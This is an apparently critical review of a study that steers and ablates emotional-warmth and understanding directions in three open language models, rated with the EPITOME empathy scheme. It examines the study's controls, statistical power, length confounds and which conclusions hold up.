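The study's labels come from EPITOME, a scheme for rating empathy in written mental-health support. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) describes how crowdworkers were trained to rate replies to distressed people from 0 to 2 on three kinds of empathy. Jisun used two of them, emotional warmth and understanding. For emotional warmth, "Everything will be fine" scores 1 because it only hints at concern, while "I feel really sad for you" scores 2. For understanding, "I understand how you feel" scores 1, while "This must be terrifying" scores 2 because it names the feeling.

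For each quality, Jisun ran 100 exchanges rated 2 and 100 rated 0 through Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Because the groups also differ in wording, Jisun estimated how well they could be distinguished by surface text alone and removed that part before measuring the separation. On held-out exchanges, the groups still differed by 0.67 to 1.10 standard deviations. Jisun used this adjusted separation to choose the main layer for steering but did not adjust the vector itself, so the vector may also reflect the differences in wording.

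Each model then answered 50 prompts, 40 about emotional problems and 10 neutral, with greedy decoding, at steering strengths from −8 to +8. Two judges, GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, scored warmth and understanding from 1 to 7. The third measure came from a classifier that Jisun trained on the EPITOME labels. Its score for each quality is the probability-weighted mean of the three levels, so it runs from 0 to 2.

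Steering clearly changed the text. At strength +8, the warmth vector reduced the similarity between Qwen's steered and unsteered answers to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. A random direction matched by spread reduced it only to 0.94, but that random vector was also shorter. When Jisun matched random directions to the understanding vector by length, they changed the text about as much as that vector did. A large change in the text is therefore evidence that the intervention was strong, but not that it affected empathy. In one example, about a sibling who had stopped talking after an argument, answers from two conditions shared few words but received nearly the same ratings from GPT-4o.

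### A large contrast and a small one

For the first positive control, Jisun compared unsteered answers to emotional and neutral prompts. A reply to someone in distress should be much warmer than a reply to a factual question. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, for 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts:

| Quality | Model | GPT-4o | Moonshot | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Llama | 4.16 | 3.19 | 2.93 |
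| Warmth | Qwen | 4.26 | 2.98 | 2.67 |
| Warmth | Gemma | 3.65 | 3.26 | 4.39 |
| Understanding | Llama | 2.65 | −0.06 | 0.70 |
| Understanding | Qwen | 3.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Understanding | Gemma | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.67 |

All three measures easily detect the difference in warmth, but their results for understanding differ. GPT-4o finds a large difference in understanding in every model, while Moonshot finds one only in Gemma. With 10 neutral prompts, the classifier found no significant differences in understanding. After Jisun added 30 more, the differences were significant for Llama (0.62) and Gemma (0.67), but the difference for Qwen was 0.00. The classifier takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it might just have been responding to emotional prompts. Jisun tested this by replacing every prompt with the same placeholder, and the difference in warmth hardly changed.

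GPT-4o's large differences don't prove that it can measure understanding. Emotional prompts tend to bring out warmth and understanding together, so a judge that based both scores on warmth would produce the same pattern.

The second positive control tested a difference much closer to the one steering might produce. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and closing, but in the middle, one named the person's particular experience and the other acknowledged it only in general terms. The classifier gave the more understanding reply a higher score for understanding in 11 of the 16 pairs, and the average difference across all pairs was 0.12 points. This difference was not significant (d = 0.38, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, p = 0.16). The warmth scores differed by an average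 of only 0.09 points, which suggests the pairs were reasonably well matched on warmth.

The classifier's training data may explain part of the failure. Of the 3,081 Reddit replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled, only 115 have the middle level of understanding, compared with 899 that have the middle level of warmth. When Jisun tested the classifier on 617 held-out items, it never predicted the middle level of understanding. Its scores can still fall between 0 and 2, because it can divide the probability between the two extremes. But it mainly learned to tell replies that show understanding from replies that don't, so it is poorly trained to detect a small increase in understanding.

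### Why the flat result for understanding is called unmeasurable

Adding the understanding vector left the understanding scores flat in all three models. Jisun calls this result unmeasurable rather than reporting no effect. A slight increase in understanding from steering would probably resemble the difference within the 16 pairs, which the classifier had not been shown to detect.

This is more careful than reporting a null, but "unmeasurable" may be too strong. With 16 pairs, the smallest difference that the control had an 80% chance of detecting was d = 2.8 / √16 = 0.70. If the classifier's true response was the observed 0.38, the control would have detected it only about one time in three. With 50 prompts, the steering experiment would detect an effect of the same size about three times in four, assuming the scores varied as much as they did in the pairs. The steering experiment may therefore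 have been more sensitive than the control that Jisun used to disqualify it. A larger control might have shown that the classifier can measure a small change.

Jisun also ran the second control only on the classifier. GPT-4o had separated emotional from neutral prompts in every model, but it never scored the 16 pairs. Its understanding scores were flat too, and without that test we can't tell whether it would have detected a small change. "Inconclusive" better describes the evidence for both measures.

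### Why the warmth result counts as a partial effect

Adding the warmth vector did raise the classifier's warmth score. The table compares the gain at strength +8 with the natural gap, which is the difference between unsteered answers to emotional and neutral prompts:

| Model | Gain | Natural gap | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama | +0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
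| Gemma | +0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

The neutral prompts contributed almost nothing to Qwen's gain. If they contributed exactly zero, the average gain on the 40 emotional prompts would be 0.29 × 50 / 40 = 0.36 points, about a third of the gap.

Jisun points out that a flat result means nothing without a positive control, whereas a measure that registers a change has already shown that it can respond. But a score can also rise because of a shift b, so the result still needs sham controls. In Qwen, the gain was larger than that from any of 12 random directions of the same length at the same layer. The random directions changed the score by an average of +0.016, and the real gain was about 5 standard deviations above that average. Because 12 directions can't give a p-value below 0.077, Jisun treats this comparison as supporting evidence and not as a test in its own right. If the effects of random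 directions are roughly normally distributed, fewer than one in a thousand would raise the score that much, although 12 directions are too few to check that assumption.

The study included a stricter sham, a vector for understanding, which is another kind of empathy. Adding this vector to Qwen did not raise the warmth score. Jisun reports that the warmth vector raised the score by 0.31 points more than the understanding vector did (95% interval 0.21 to 0.43). The paper's separate changes, +0.29 for warmth and −0.09 for understanding, imply a difference of 0.38, but either figure supports the claim that the effect is specific to the warmth vector. The score also rose with each increase in strength (p = 0.0001 in a trend test).

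The results in the other two models are weaker. Llama's gain appeared only at layer 10, which had the largest separation before Jisun adjusted for surface wording. After the adjustment, the selected layer was 5. Steering there produced no gain, but it also hardly changed the text, so the intervention may have been too weak. In Gemma, Jisun raised the steering strength as far as 24. This changed the text much more, but the warmth gain never exceeded 0.05, so low strength doesn't explain the small effect.

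The judges' scores only partly support the Qwen result. GPT-4o's warmth score rose by 0.66 points between strengths −8 and +8, while Moonshot's showed no clear increase. Jisun had set one point on the 1–7 scale as the smallest change that matters in practice, and the GPT-4o increase is smaller than that even across the whole range of strengths. The classifier may also be responding to emotional wording, such as more uses of "so sorry", that readers would not find warmer. Comparing the warmth vector with random directions can't rule this out, because that wording may be what the warmth vector changes.

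### Removing the understanding direction from Gemma

Jisun also tested ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding one. At every layer and token, Jisun subtracted the part of the activation along the vector to find out whether the model needs that direction to produce empathic answers. For shams, Jisun removed five random directions in the same way.

The clearest result came from removing the understanding direction from Gemma. On 50 prompts, GPT-4o's understanding score fell by 0.40 points compared with the shams (95% interval 0.30 to 0.51). The classifier's score fell by 0.20, from 0.31 to 0.11. The classifier had failed on the 16 pairs, but Jisun accepts this result because the drop is about as large as Gemma's gap between emotional and neutral prompts (0.21), which the classifier had detected.

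The ablation also shortened the answers from an average of 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores. Jisun therefore fitted a regression that adjusted for length, and then one that also compared answers to the same prompt:

| Adjustment | GPT-4o, understanding | GPT-4o, warmth | Classifier, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Length | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
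| Length and prompt | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

GPT-4o's understanding score rose by 0.0067 points for each extra word. A difference of 34 words therefore accounts for 34 × 0.0067 = 0.23 points, which reduces the drop from 0.40 to 0.17. Comparing answers to the same prompt reduces it further, to 0.13. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from −0.35 to +0.08, so it includes both zero and a drop nearly as large as the original. The classifier's drop hardly changes after both adjustments, and its interval, from −0.35 to −0.03, still excludes zero.

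Adjusting for length is risky because the ablation changed the length. Comparing ablated and ordinary answers of 80 words, for example, means comparing unusually long ablated answers with unusually short ordinary ones. The ablation may have barely affected those long answers. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that controlling for something the treatment affects can bias the estimate in either direction and by any amount. It also reports that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals controlled for such a variable or used one to drop cases.

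Length may also be part of the real effect. If the ablation removes a sentence such as "It must hurt that your brother won't reply", the answer becomes both shorter and less understanding. Adjusting for length would remove some of the change the experimenter wants to measure. The fall from 0.40 to 0.13 could therefore mean that the judge merely rewards length, but it doesn't prove that.

Jisun acknowledges that the ablation may have changed other features of the answers, such as how specific they were, and relies mainly on the classifier. This is reasonable because the classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of an answer, so later text can't raise its score. Giving GPT-4o only the first 50 words of every answer would have protected its scores in a similar way. GPT-4o would then have scored the same part of each answer without a statistical adjustment, but it would have missed any understanding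 expressed later.

### Small samples and an inconclusive human panel

Jisun reports the smallest effect that some of the comparisons could detect. For the Gemma ablation, which used 50 prompts, it was 0.16 points. The formula from the previous section gives a similar figure. The paired differences in GPT-4o's score had a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.39 / √50 = 0.15 points. The Llama and Qwen ablations used only 15 prompts each and could detect only effects of about one point or more. They would probably have missed a drop of 0.40 like Gemma's, so the study can't show that Gemma is the only one of the three that needs this direction.

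Early results from small samples also shrank when Jisun repeated them with more prompts. One estimate of the warmth vector's effect in Llama, based on LLM judging (the study's only LLM judges are GPT-4o and Moonshot), fell from +1.38 with 8 prompts to +0.62 with 50. The second estimate's 95% interval was −0.04 to +1.26, which implies a standard error of about 0.33. With 8 prompts, the standard error would have been about 0.33 × √(50/8) = 0.83, so chance could easily explain the first estimate's difference from zero or from the later result. Gemma's ablation effect also shrank, from −0.53 with 15 prompts to −0.40 with 50. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample size, warns that pilot studies are too small to give valid estimates of effect size. The problem is worse when researchers follow up only the largest pilot effects, because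 luck is most likely to have inflated those.

To find out whether people would notice the change in warmth, Jisun recruited six unpaid volunteers. They compared eight pairs of answers from Qwen, each with one answer steered with the warmth vector and one unsteered. These were mixed with 16 pairs written as positive controls, eight for warmth and eight for understanding. When the volunteers expressed a preference on the controls, they chose the intended answer in 23 of 42 comparisons for warmth and 21 of 47 for understanding, both close to chance. For the steered pairs, they preferred the unsteered answer 16 times and the steered one 13 times, and judged the two equal 19 times. Because the volunteers had failed the positive controls, Jisun does not take this as evidence that people perceive no change.

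The panel may have failed because the volunteers missed real differences, or because the pairs didn't differ in the way Jisun intended. Nobody had independently confirmed the order of the pairs before the test. The same doubt applies to the classifier's second control, because Jisun wrote those 16 pairs too. If readers don't see more understanding in the replies that are supposed to show it, the classifier may have been right not to separate them clearly from the others.

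Even experts disagree about this quality. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts apply the EPITOME scheme to real conversations. The median agreement between two experts was 0.29 for understanding and 0.53 for warmth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.59 for understanding. A better judge than Jisun's classifier may therefore exist, but it would still have to pass the finer control.

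### Which conclusions survive

Jisun, the paper's only author, did not preregister the study, so readers can't verify that Jisun chose Qwen's warmth result as the primary analysis before seeing that Qwen had the largest effect. All three steered models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger or newer models may respond differently.

A more specific problem is that the steering vectors and the classifier both come from the same EPITOME labels, so they may share any quirk in how the crowdworkers applied them. Kumar and colleagues examined a set of EPITOME conversations and found that crowdworkers saw strong understanding in 50% of them, while experts saw it in 20%. If the crowdworkers also gave high warmth ratings to certain stock phrases, the vector could add those phrases and the classifier could score them highly. Jisun's study did not train GPT-4o on these labels, so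 its agreement on Qwen is useful, but the evidence is incomplete because there was no such agreement on Moonshot.

The best-supported conclusion is that the warmth vector raises an automatic warmth score in Qwen. The effect grew with steering strength, exceeded the effects of random directions and did not appear with the understanding vector. After Jisun corrected for multiple tests, seven of 36 steering comparisons remained significant. All seven involved the warmth vector, four in Qwen and three in Llama. It is still unknown whether readers would find the answers warmer.

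The Gemma ablation is suggestive. Removing the direction lowered the classifier's understanding score more than removing random directions did, and adjusting for length did not remove the difference. But Jisun singled out this result from a larger set of ablations, and the classifier is a crude measure of understanding. Another study would need to repeat the ablation with a measure that has passed a finer control.

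The study doesn't show that empathy in general resists steering. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) also steered Llama 3.1 8B, but added the vector at one early layer and only at the last 15 tokens. Three people, after practising on 75 other items, rated the emotional quality of the answers from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.50 with this method, 2.61 with the vector added at every layer and token, and 2.38 without steering. Each condition had only 10 to 46 answers. The advantage over steering everywhere was significant, but the paper doesn't list the comparison with unsteered answers among its significant results for emotional quality.

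Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defines empathy as a willingness to set a task aside to help someone, and reports a 65.3% success rate for steering Qwen2.5 7B. That behaviour is different from sounding warm, so the result doesn't contradict Jisun's. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) agrees with Jisun's broader point that a direction which detects a behaviour may not control it. However, Jisun's data don't establish that control failed for understanding, because the measures could have missed a small effect.
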